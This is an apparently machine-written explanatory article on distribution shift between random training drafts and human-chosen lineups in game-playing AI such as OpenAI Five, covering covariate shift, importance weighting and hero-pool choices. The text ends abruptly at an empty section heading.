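# Random drafts and restricted hero pools: distribution shift between training and human play in team game AI

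## What are hero drafts, hero pools and covariate shift?

Team video games such as Dota 2, Honor of Kings and Pokémon are common test beds for artificial intelligence, partly because the game changes with the characters on each side. Before play begins, people choose their characters from a roster of a hundred or more, often to exploit a weakness in the other side's choices. AI agents mostly learn from games in which a computer draws the teams at random or the developers permit only a few characters. An agent therefore trains on a different mix of teams from the mix it later faces in games against people. Researchers call this kind of difference distribution shift. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 while supporting 17 of the game's 117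 characters.

### A match and its draft

Dota 2, Honor of Kings and League of Legends are multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs). Two teams of five players defend bases at opposite ends of a map, and the first team to destroy the main structure in the enemy's base wins. Each player controls one character, called a hero, throughout the game. Weak computer-controlled creatures march towards each base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing them, and grow stronger as the game goes on. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes.

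Every hero has its own abilities, which interact with those of other heroes. The Dota 2 hero Anti-Mage drains an opponent's mana, the resource that heroes spend on abilities. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes Anti-Mage as a natural counter to Medusa, who needs mana to stay alive. Heroes also help their allies. In Honor of Kings, MingShiyin strengthens allies' normal attacks, which suits the shooter HouYi. How good a hero is therefore depends on the other nine in the game. Experienced players learn these relations over years. *The Art of Drafting* (2018) treats the choice of heroes, made before the match starts, as critical to the outcome.

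The draft is the phase in which the two sides pick their heroes, usually in turn, from a hero pool, which is the set of heroes the rules allow. The five heroes on one side are a team composition, and all ten together are a lineup. In Honor of Kings, the first team picks one hero, the teams then alternate two picks at a time, and the second team makes the last single pick. Professional play adds bans, each of which removes a hero for both sides. *BPCoach* (2023), a study of drafting in the game's professional league, gives the full sequence as four bans, six picks, four more bans and the last four picks. The final pick is valuable because the other team can't respond to it. In a match between GK and eStarPro, GK used it to pick Nezha, who counters Marco Polo, a hero eStarPro had already chosen.

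Dota 2's professional format, Captains Mode, has more bans. Soetjipto's *A new approach to Captains Mode draft order in patch 7.34* describes one version. The team with first pick bans three heroes, then two, then two, while its opponent bans four, then one, then two. Each team picks one hero, then three, then one. The 14 bans and ten picks remove 24 heroes from the pool, and the team picking second gets the last counter-pick. Patch 7.40 changed the ban order again, according to Hawk Live's *Valve have finally impacted the Dota 2 pro scene*.

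Some draft rules apply across a whole match series. Honor of Kings' *Global Ban&Pick Rules* (2025) let a team use each hero only once in a series, so a team that plays six games under these rules must use thirty different heroes.

Pokémon has no draft in this sense. In its official tournament format, the Video Game Championships (VGC), each player arrives with six Pokémon already configured, and both players then simultaneously choose which four to use. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 10¹³⁹ possible teams. For distribution shift, the pair of teams corresponds to the lineup in a MOBA.

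### Policies, self-play and random drafting

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. It outputs a probability for each available action based on the history of observations, 7.5 times a second, or some 20,000 times a game. Five copies of the network control the team's five heroes, each with an extra input that indicates which hero it controls. One set of parameters therefore has to work for every hero in the pool and every lineup. OpenAI used a separate search procedure for drafting, and the policy takes over once the ten heroes are fixed.

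*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer used. Self-play needs no human games, and the opponent improves as the agent does. But it doesn't determine which heroes are in the game, so the developers have to decide that separately.

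The simplest way to choose lineups for training is random drafting, in which a computer picks each game's heroes at random from the pool. Berner and colleagues used it because human opponents may bring any team, so the agent needs practice with many. They also hypothesised that variety encourages exploration and keeps the agent from settling too early on a narrow style of play. In an experiment on pool size, they sampled five heroes for each team independently, so the same hero could appear on both sides, which an ordinary draft forbids. If every five-hero team from a pool of 17 is equally likely, only about 13% of such draws give two teams with no hero in common.

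### How many lineups there are

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, ignoring order. With 17 heroes, there are C(17,5) = 6,188 possible first teams and C(12,5) = 792 possible second teams from the remaining 12 heroes, which gives 4,900,896 lineups. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the paper on Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings, reports the same figure. This count treats the two sides as distinct and ignores which player has which hero.

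| Heroes in the pool | Possible lineups |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 4,900,896 |
| 18 | 11,027,016 |
| 40 | 213,610,453,056 |
| 102 | about 5.37 × 10¹⁵ |
| 126 | about 4.85 × 10¹⁶ |

Honor of Kings had 102 heroes when Chen and colleagues wrote, and Angliss and colleagues used a Dota 2 roster of 126. Each match has ten slots to fill, so the number of possible lineups grows roughly as the tenth power of the pool size. Going from 17 heroes to 18 more than doubles it, and over half of the lineups from the larger pool contain the new hero. A given pool of 17 heroes allows about one in ten billion of the lineups possible with all 126.

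### The lineup as an input

Covariate shift is a term from statistics that applies here if we treat the lineup as the input and the result of the game as the output. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a general framework, in which the "context" is whatever determines the task at the start and stays the same until the end, such as the random seed that generates a game level. In Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range. A lineup is a context in this sense because nobody can change heroes after the draft.

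Write c for a lineup, with a note of which team the agent plays. Then:

- p(c) is the probability that c comes up in a training game. Under a uniform draw of two non-overlapping teams from 17 heroes, p(c) is 1/4,900,896 for every lineup.
- q(c) is the probability that c comes up in a game that people draft.
- w(c) is the agent's win rate on c against some stated set of opponents.

The average win rate over training lineups weights each w(c) by how often the lineup occurs:

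W_p = Σ p(c) w(c)

where the sum runs over all lineups. An agent that wins 90% of the time on half of the draws and 70% on the other half has a W_p of 80%. Putting q in place of p gives W_q, the average over the lineups that people draft.

Human drafts are far from uniform. GosuGamers' *The International 2026 Group Stage meta overview* (2026) covers the first 109 games of that year's Dota 2 world championship. Teams picked Hoodwink 55 times. They banned Treant Protector in 101 games and picked it in the other eight, winning seven. Twenty-two heroes were neither picked nor banned in any game, including Anti-Mage and Medusa, the textbook counter and the hero it counters. A uniform draw from the same 127 heroes would have put each of them in eight or nine games on average. Because drafters choose heroes to fit together, q is likely to be even more uneven over whole lineups than over single heroes.

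There is also no single q, because professionals, casual players and people who have studied a particular agent will draft differently, and each patch changes which heroes are worth picking.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea of covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000) and defines it as p_tr(y|x) = p_te(y|x) while p_tr(x) ≠ p_te(x), where x is the input, y is the outcome, and "tr" and "te" stand for training and test. For lineups, p and q differ while w(c) stays the same for every c. The agent plays each lineup as well as before but meets some of them more often, which is enough to make W_q differ from W_p.

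The condition on w can easily fail. An agent trains against itself but plays exhibition matches against people, so its win rate on a given lineup may change along with the lineup's frequency. The change in win rate is a separate kind of shift, which *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) lists as class-posterior shift, meaning a change in the outcome for a given input. To isolate covariate shift, an experimenter has to keep the agent and its opponents fixed and vary only the lineups.

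The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. Random drafting from 17 heroes puts every lineup of those heroes in the support of p and leaves out every lineup that contains an eighteenth. If people may pick the eighteenth hero, q includes lineups outside the support of p. This is worse than a change in frequencies because, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows, the training distribution fixes the relation between input and outcome only where it puts some probability. Two functions can agree on every training lineup and differ by any amount elsewhere. So no number of games drawn from p can establish w(c) for a lineup with the new hero. Somebody has to play that lineup or assume that the new hero is similar enough to the old ones.

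A lineup can be in the support of the training distribution and still never be played in training. Random drafting from 40 heroes could produce any of 213 billion lineups, but a run of a hundred million games would leave more than 99.9% of them unplayed. Whether an agent can play the rest well depends on how well its skill transfers from the lineups it did play.

### Who sets the lineup, and from what

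In Dota 2's All Random mode, the computer assigns each player a hero. An agent trained on random drafts from the same pool should average W_p in this mode against the opponents used to measure w.

In Captains Mode, both sides draft to win. Chen and colleagues model the draft as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the resulting q depends on both drafters. If a program drafts for the agent, its picks affect q, and a good program will steer towards lineups with a high w(c). The human captain tries to get lineups with a low w(c) but controls only half of the picks.

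In reverse draft, a rare mode that win.gg recommends to players, captains pick heroes for the opposing side, so the agent has no say in its own team. An adversary who could set all ten heroes and knew the agent's weaknesses would choose the allowed lineup with the lowest w(c). The agent's prospects would then depend on that minimum rather than on W_p or W_q.

Developers can also narrow the set of lineups in two ways. They can allow only a few heroes but let them combine freely, as OpenAI did, or they can allow only a few fixed teams. Tencent's researchers began their training with fixed teams. They divided 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and within each group the same five heroes always faced the same other five. That training includes all 40 heroes but only four pairings of teams, whereas random drafting from a pool of 17 heroes allows 4.9 million lineups. An agent trained on the fixed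 teams would have no experience with most combinations of heroes, while an agent trained on the small pool would have none with most of the roster. Angliss and colleagues study fixed teams in Pokémon. They draw both players' teams uniformly from a set and vary the size of the set, down to a single team used for both training and testing.

These distinctions matter to evaluators because every win rate is an average over some distribution of lineups, whether or not that distribution is stated. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that neglecting covariate shift can cause a model to fail outright, and opponents in a team game have a motive to cause that failure. The quantities also differ greatly in how hard they are to measure. Developers can easily estimate W_p by running random lineups against older versions of the agent. Estimating W_q requires human drafts, and the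 estimate goes out of date with the next patch. To find the lowest w(c), someone trying to make the agent lose must search through at least millions of lineups.

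## Why can an agent trained on some lineups fail on others?

An agent can win nearly all its training games and still lose often once people draft. The lineup may have been rare in training or missing from it. Human opponents may play a familiar lineup in an unfamiliar way, or somebody may have searched for a lineup that the agent plays badly. These causes often occur together, and more varied training lineups won't fix all of them. Some losses also come from lineups so weak that nobody could have won often with them.

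### Rare and missing lineups

In Honor of Kings, experienced players pair MingShiyin with the shooter HouYi whenever they can. A random draft from all 102 heroes puts both on a given team in about one game in 500. An agent trained on such drafts gets little practice playing with the pair or against it.

More training doesn't automatically fix this, because it improves the average win rate, which a rare lineup barely affects. If a lineup comes up in 1% of games and the agent's win rate on it drops from 40% to zero, W_p falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that training ends within ε of the best possible average, since no real run finds the exact optimum. If the situations that expose a bad habit have a total probability of ε or less, a policy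 with that habit can still count as near-optimal.

They also tested this in small maze games. In one, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". They trained the mouse with domain randomisation, which draws each training situation at random from a fixed distribution. Random drafting is an example of this method, and Berner and colleagues make the same comparison. The mouse kept going to the corner unless mazes with the cheese elsewhere made up about 10% of training. A second game had a similar threshold, while in a third about 1% was enough. The failure should have the same cause in Dota 2, although these percentages won't carry over.

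A lineup that never occurs in training is a harder case. Suppose none of the 17 heroes in a training pool can turn invisible, but an eighteenth hero, outside the pool, can. The agent has never had to guess where an invisible enemy is, so training has never rewarded it for guessing well. An agent trained on fixed teams has the same problem with new combinations of familiar heroes.

*Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on how much an idealised agent can lose if it plays an unfamiliar cooperative team as it would play the most similar team from training. The paper describes each team member by a list of numbers for capabilities such as speed and accuracy, and assumes that rewards and events in the game depend linearly on these numbers. Compared with optimal play, the agent loses at most K × D, where D is the distance between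 the two teams' capabilities. The factor K grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The result supports the intuition that an agent should cope with a new hero who resembles an old one, but it is a weak guarantee for a MOBA. A game of 20,000 steps needs a γ very close to 1, which makes K huge. Linearity also means that each hero's contribution adds to the others', whereas MingShiyin is worth more when HouYi is on the team. Mahajan and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards that only need to be smooth in the capabilities, but their setting still has no opponent who picks heroes to make the game harder for the agent.

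### Unfamiliar play and deliberate selection

If an agent's copies always fight early, it will rarely face a Medusa team in self-play that avoids fights until Medusa is strong. People might play that way with the same ten heroes. This isn't covariate shift, because w(c) itself changes. Changing how often the lineup occurs in training therefore won't help if the copies keep playing it the same way.

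Pokémon gives some evidence on this, because Angliss and colleagues trained and tested some agents with a single team, which rules out any change in lineups. Their best one-team agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Five games per opponent is a tiny sample, though, and they report that strong players could adapt and beat the agent after enough games in a row. More tellingly, a new agent trained solely to beat a fixed one won about 100% of the time after three million training steps.

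Three of the one-team agents beat each other in a circle. The first, trained against its own past versions, won 83 of 100 games against the second, which had started by imitating people. The second beat the third by the same score, and the third beat the first 62 to 38. So an agent's win rate with a given team means little unless we know which opponent it faced.

An opponent can exploit an agent's weak lineups by selecting them deliberately, without playing in an unusual way. The audience effectively did this for one side in a 2018 exhibition game that OpenAI Five lost. A high average win rate puts almost no limit on how low w(c) can be for the worst lineup, and an adversary will look for that lineup. An agent with a W_p of 97.6% could lose every game on 2.4% of equally likely lineups, which is more than 117,000 lineups with a pool of 17 heroes. Someone trying lineups at random would find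 one of these after about 42 attempts on average, and a good player would choose more deliberately.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* that no learner can in general minimise its error on the worst input unless it sees every input with its correct answer. For an agent in a team game, that would mean playing every lineup during training.

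### Weak lineups and badly played lineups

A low win rate on a lineup can mean that the agent plays it badly or that the heroes are weak. To separate the two, let w*(c) be the best win rate that any policy could achieve with lineup c against the stated opponents. The learning shortfall is

r(c) = w*(c) − w(c).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same quantity, measured in reward instead of wins, and call it expected regret. Since w = w* − r, the change in the average win rate between training and human drafts splits into two parts:

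W_q − W_p = Σ (q(c) − p(c)) w(c)
= Σ (q(c) − p(c)) w*(c) − Σ (q(c) − p(c)) r(c).

The first sum is the change in the strength of the lineups the agent receives. The second measures how far the games have shifted towards lineups that the agent plays below their potential.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which all lineups fall into three classes:

| Class of lineup | Share in training, p | Share in human drafts, q | Agent's win rate, w | Best possible, w* | Shortfall, r |
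| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mixed teams | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Opponents have a well-coordinated team | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Opponents have strong counters | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In training, the average win rate is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.976. With the human shares, the average is 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.868, so the agent loses 13.2% of its games instead of 2.4%.

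The average has fallen by 0.108, and the shares have changed by −0.70, +0.61 and +0.09. Multiplying these changes by w* and adding up gives −0.061, the part of the fall that even a perfect player would have suffered. Multiplying them by r and adding up gives 0.047, the part due to learning shortfall. Weaker lineups therefore account for more than half of the fall, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to poor generalisation.

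The split also shows where training would help most. The agent's win rate is lowest when opponents have strong counters, but perfect play would raise it there only from 40% to 45%. Since a tenth of human games fall in that class, W_q would rise by half a percentage point. Perfect play against well-coordinated teams would add 4.9 points. An adversary would still choose the countered lineups, so the minimum stays at 0.40 whatever the shares are. Training could raise that minimum to 0.45 at most, and raising it further would require a better draft.

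In practice nobody knows w*(c). Developers can train a specialist on one lineup and use its win rate as a lower estimate, but that estimate depends on the opponents they choose. Against a fixed agent, a specialist may win nearly every game, as it did in the Pokémon experiments. Almost any lineup would then look strong, and nearly all of an agent's losses would count as learning shortfall. w* reflects the strength of the heroes themselves only if the opponents are hard to exploit.

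### Reweighting the training games

If developers know both p and q, they can estimate W_q from random-draft games without running any human-drafted ones. They count each game q(c)/p(c) times, a method called importance weighting. It works because

W_q = Σ q(c) w(c) = Σ p(c) × (q(c)/p(c)) × w(c).

In the example, the weights are about 0.22 for ordinary teams, 7.8 for games against well-coordinated teams and 10 for games against strong counters. The same weights can also be used in training, so that errors in heavily weighted games count more. Either way, the method assumes that w(c) stays the same, so it can't correct for people who play a lineup differently.

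It also fails where p(c) = 0. If 10% of human drafts include a hero who never appeared in training, the division is undefined for those drafts, and the remaining games represent only the other 90%. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, formally state the requirement as absolute continuity, which means that anything that can happen in the test must have a non-zero chance in training.

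Even when the condition holds, large weights waste data, because a few games dominate the average. The usual measure of this waste is the effective sample size, the number of games drawn directly from q that would give an equally precise estimate. For N games drawn from p, a common approximation is

N / (1 + Var_p(q/p)),

where Var_p(q/p) is the variance of the weights under p. The example has a variance of about 5.49, so the effective sample size is 15% of N, and 10,000 random-draft games are worth about 1,500 human-drafted ones. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that this formula rests on several poor approximations and ignores what one is trying to estimate. For the win rate in the example, a more direct calculation of the variance gives about 12%.

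Grouping lineups into three broad classes understates the problem. Suppose instead that people spread their games evenly over 1,000 of the 4.9 million lineups from a pool of 17. To match human play, each of those lineups gets a weight of about 4,900 and all others get zero. Ten million random-draft games would then be about as informative about human play as 2,000 games with the lineups people use.

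Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen cap on the largest weights can speed up learning, though it adds some bias. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance, and finds that optimising them improves results. But if a game developer knows q, it is usually easier to draw training lineups from it directly, because the simulator can run any lineup of supported heroes.

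What if we know only how different p and q are? The total variation distance between them is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |q(c) − p(c)|,

the share of games that would have to move from one lineup to another to turn p into q. Moving a game can change the result by at most one win, so

|W_q − W_p| ≤ TV(p, q).

Loukas and colleagues give a version without the ½, which is twice as loose. In the example, the distance is 0.70 and the actual fall is 0.108. If we also know that every win rate lies between 0.40 and 0.99, we can multiply the distance by 0.59, which lowers the bound to 0.41. With human games on 1,000 lineups, the distance is 0.9998 and the bound is uninformative.

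Total variation distance treats two lineups as equally different whether they differ by one hero or ten. In *Learning Where to Learn*, Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025) use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They show that the average error on test inputs is at most the average error on training inputs plus a multiple of this distance, provided that both the true relation and the learned one are smooth. For lineups, smoothness would mean that replacing one hero has little effect. Counter-picks are an exception, because players choose them for the large effect that changing one hero can have.

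### When the training mix changes what the agent learns

Changing the lineups while keeping the agent fixed doesn't show whether a different training mix would have produced a better agent. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the classic result on this question. If a model can represent the true relation between input and output, then with enough data it needs no reweighting. If it can't, the best weights are q/p.

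If we fit a straight line to a curve, the line can't match the curve everywhere. It will fit best where most of the data lie, so moving the data moves the line. A model that can represent the curve itself doesn't have this problem, because the true curve is the best fit at every point. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) uses a similar argument to prove that for each input, no model has a higher expected log-likelihood than the true one, so none has a higher average under any mix of inputs.

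An agent's policy is not a fitted curve, but a similar argument applies. If one network could reach w*(c) on every lineup, it would have the highest possible average under p, q and any other mix. The choice of mix matters once the network has to compromise. Suppose that its limited capacity leaves only two options:

| Policy | Ordinary mixed teams | Against well-coordinated teams | Against strong counters | W_p | W_q |
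| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.976 | 0.868 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.954 | 0.899 |

Training on random drafts favours A, while training on human drafts favours B. A larger network that reached 0.99, 0.97 and 0.45 would beat both under either mix.

The amount of training data matters as well as capacity, because Shimodaira's result assumes unlimited data. For moderate samples, he found that the best weights lie between uniform ones and q/p. An agent that has hardly ever played a lineup may play it badly even if its network can represent the right moves. Later theory mostly supports his result. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, when the model can represent the truth, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that even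 very flexible models need weights if they cannot represent the true function.

Reweighting often has a limited effect on large neural networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect faded as training went on, although some standard forms of regularisation partly restored it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on image classification, found the same fading. These networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of images, and once they classified every image correctly, reweighting had little further effect. A self-play agent never reaches that point because it keeps generating new games, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to it.

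Hidden information is an exception because it causes failures that more capacity can't fix. In a Pokémon match, each player at first reveals only two of the four chosen Pokémon, so the opponent has to guess the other two. If training picks the four at random, the agent learns to expect random choices, and its guesses will be wrong against people who choose well. The best policy then depends on the training mix. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) analyses this problem for training programmes that adapt their tasks to the learner. A related thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), reports severely degraded performance in some environments. In a MOBA, both teams can see all ten heroes once the draft is over, so the lineup itself doesn't cause this problem.

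### Is random drafting a safe default?

The best theoretical argument for random drafting comes from Loukas and colleagues. They show that training on the uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee across all test distributions that are sufficiently spread out, as measured by entropy. A developer who has no idea how people will draft could reasonably take this as support for drawing lineups uniformly.

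The theorem assumes that training reaches the same average error whichever distribution it uses, which is doubtful for games because more variety means less practice with each team. Angliss and colleagues gave their agents equal amounts of training. An agent that had learned a single team beat one that had learned 30 by 92 games to 8 on the team both had learned, but the 30-team agent did better on unfamiliar teams. The result doesn't show whether the 30-team agent lacked capacity or just practice. Berner and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Dota 2, where a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by about 20%.

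The guarantee also weakens quickly as human drafts become more concentrated. If people use only 1,000 of the 4.9 million lineups, Loukas and colleagues' bound rules out total failure only when the agent's error rate on uniform drafts is below about 0.02%. An agent that failed on all 1,000 of those lineups and no others would have an error rate of about 0.02% on uniform drafts. Loukas and colleagues note that the theorem is less relevant to developers who know something about the test distribution.

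Developers usually know something about which lineups their agent will face. About 86% of uniform random Dota 2 drafts would include at least one of the 22 heroes that teams ignored early in the 2026 world championship. For an agent that only has to play professionals on that patch, most training games would therefore use lineups that its opponents did not want to play. Random drafts would be more useful for an agent that has to play well after the next patch or against opponents who deliberately pick unusual heroes.

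Robotics has a similar debate, where engineers randomise a simulator's physics in the hope that a controller will work on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a wider range covers more differences from reality but makes learning harder and may make the controller more cautious. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, for simple linear systems, randomisation can use data as efficiently as the best alternative if the engineers choose the sampling distribution well. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known limits on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality require at least a finite set of actions. OpenAI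 Five has a finite set of actions, but its opponents can adapt to beat it, which a physical machine doesn't do to its controller.

Copying human drafts exactly isn't always best either. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, a learner with limited computing time can sometimes do better by training on a different distribution from the one it will face. The proof concerns artificial logical functions and doesn't show how to choose training drafts for a game. A more practical problem is that human drafts leave out most lineups, and an adversary can choose one of those. A mixture of 80% human-like drafts and 20% random ones would keep every lineup in the pool possible, and q/p would never exceed 1.25.

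Training on a mixture still leaves rare lineups rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a different approach, in which an adversary keeps choosing the training situations with the largest shortfall and the agent learns to reduce it. They prove that if the agent comes within ε of the best possible result in this contest, it is also within ε of optimal play under any mix of the same situations. The proof allows the policy to be any rule, so it doesn't account for the limits of a real network. Choosing situations by shortfall rather than low win rate also matters. In the three-class example, an adversary that looked for low win rates would keep choosing the countered lineups, where the agent can gain at most five points.

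In the maze experiments, approximate versions of this method mostly did better than domain randomisation. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the underlying mazes, all of them taught the mouse to look for the cheese. They did worse when such mazes were even rarer, because most versions could find few or none to practise on. In a more complex game with keys and chests, domain randomisation beat one version, which estimated the best possible score in a maze from the best score the agent had reached there. The agent seldom reached a high score by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate was unreliable. The same problem would arise with lineups, because a lineup that no agent has yet learned to play well looks the same as a weak one.

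## How did OpenAI Five train on random lineups, and why only 17 heroes?

OpenAI Five trained on lineups drawn at random. Its developers didn't try to match the heroes that people pick, or to favour the lineups that the agent played worst. They randomised much else in each game to prepare the agent for human opponents, but they never added most of Dota 2's heroes to the pool. Their own evidence on how hard that would have been is mixed.

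### One training game

Training games started with five randomly drawn heroes on each side. The system also varied the heroes' starting level, gold, armour, movement speed and several other statistics, so they began slightly stronger or weaker than usual. Five copies of one network controlled each side.

Both sides used the latest version of the network, except in the 20% of games against older versions. Berner and colleagues describe how the system picked those opponents. Every ten iterations, the system added the current agent to a list of past opponents. Each opponent i on the list had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current agent beat opponent i, that opponent's score fell by

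0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of opponents on the list. A loss left the score unchanged. Opponents that the agent beat easily therefore dropped out of training, while those that could still win stayed in. Dividing by pᵢ stopped an opponent's score from falling faster just because it played more often. Heroes had no such rule. If the agent kept losing with a particular lineup, that lineup came up no more often than before.

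The agent earned rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, minus whatever the other team earned. Training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than the network had predicted. OpenAI ran the games at about half normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. The machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched a new version of the network about once a minute. A 45-minute game took 90 minutes at this speed, so roughly 90 successive versions of the agent played parts of it with the same ten heroes.

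Three other randomisations changed what happened during the game:

- **Lanes.** Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. OpenAI's agents had fallen into the habit of marching down one lane as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other two. The developers responded by assigning each hero to a random subset of lanes and penalising it for leaving them. OpenAI (2018), in its June announcement of the system, adds that the penalty stopped at a random time in the game.
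- **Items.** A script bought the same items for a given hero in every match against people. In training, it swapped, added or removed some of them, so that the agent would meet opponents with unusual equipment. The drawback was that a team with random items usually played worse.
- **Roshan's health.** Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that stays in one place on the map. The system set its health anywhere between zero and the full value.

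The developers also briefly varied how much each hero pursued the team's reward instead of its own, but they stopped when this didn't seem to help.

### Why OpenAI randomised so much

The practice began with an earlier one-against-one agent. In March 2017 it could beat scripted bots, but OpenAI said it "got confused against humans". The developers randomised the units' health, speed and starting level in training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a test player was beating it consistently, they increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. These anecdotes are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with an agent that trained for equally long without the changes.

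For the five-player game, Berner and colleagues also wanted randomisation to help exploration, for example in learning to kill the monster Roshan. Early agents had no chance against Roshan at full strength, and by the time they were good enough to win, they would already have learned never to go near it. Randomisation sometimes set its health close to zero, so even a weak agent could occasionally kill it and discover the reward.

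Berner and colleagues call random heroes necessary for robustness against people, but they only hypothesise that random heroes also helped exploration. They trained agents with and without lane randomisation and found little benefit, so it may not have been necessary. But they measured skill in games against a fixed set of reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Those games can't show whether people would have found an agent trained without lane randomisation easier to exploit, which was the original worry.

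### From five heroes to 18

In the version of OpenAI Five that OpenAI announced in June 2018, both teams always played Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich, an arrangement known as a mirror match. These were five of the game's 113 heroes at the time, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. The agent could already beat amateur teams under these rules, but it only had to learn one lineup.

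In July, OpenAI announced that it had dropped the mirror match and expanded the pool from five heroes to 18, adding close-range fighters such as Axe, Slark and Sven. In its report on that August's public match, OpenAI (2018) counted 11 million possible matchups.

OpenAI started with the heroes it thought would be easiest for an AI to learn, according to nadipity, a member of its Dota team who answered questions on Reddit in April 2019. Most of these attacked from a distance and had straightforward abilities. The team later added close-range heroes and some supporting ones for balance. OpenAI also left out abilities that summon extra creatures or create illusions, which would have required the agent to control several units at once. Since the heroes weren't chosen to represent the roster, the remaining hundred or so may have been harder to learn than the first 18.

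Even the chosen heroes needed engineering work. OpenAI Five received game data as lists of numbers instead of seeing the screen, and the developers had to make sure that these included whatever mattered about each ability. nadipity recalled that they took a significant amount of time to realise that their own code was preventing the agent from seeing and attacking a missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter. The agent also struggled with the geometry of Earthshaker's Fissure, an ability that blocks movement, and did worse with that hero than with others in training.

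### The attempt at 25, and the loss of Lich

Going from five heroes to 18 had hardly slowed training, and OpenAI expected that adding more would hardly slow it either. The team put a lot of effort into adding heroes after the Dota 2 world championship, The International, in August 2018.

OpenAI didn't want to restart an expensive training run, so it used a method it called surgery to transfer the trained network's parameters to a network of a different shape. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019) mentions new heroes as one reason the inputs to OpenAI Five kept changing. In the simplest case, the weights on new inputs start at zero, so the network at first plays exactly as it did before. Further training then moves those weights away from zero if the inputs prove useful. Berner and colleagues list a surgery for "more heroes" on 27 September 2018. It added about 72,000 parameters to a network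 of 157 million, an increase of less than 0.05%.

The team added Drow Ranger and Huskar first. Once the agent played them nearly as well as the original heroes, the team expanded the pool to 25 by adding Pugna, Pudge, Venomancer, Mirana and Windranger, partly to see whether the agent could learn abilities that no hero in the old pool had.

OpenAI (2019) reported that after several weeks, the new heroes had reached about 5,000 MMR, the rating Dota 2 uses to match players of similar skill. This put them around the 95th percentile of players. They were still improving, but not fast enough to reach professional level before the April 2019 match against the world champions, so OpenAI left them out.

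The pool then shrank by one hero when OpenAI removed Lich, whose abilities had changed significantly in version 7.20 of the game. *Reworked hero abilities*, a guide on esports.net, reports that Sinister Gaze, which makes an enemy walk slowly towards Lich, replaced Sacrifice, and that Frost Shield replaced Ice Armor. Much of what the agent had learned about playing as or against Lich no longer applied. Without him, the final agent no longer supported the original mirror match.

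### The experiment with 80 heroes

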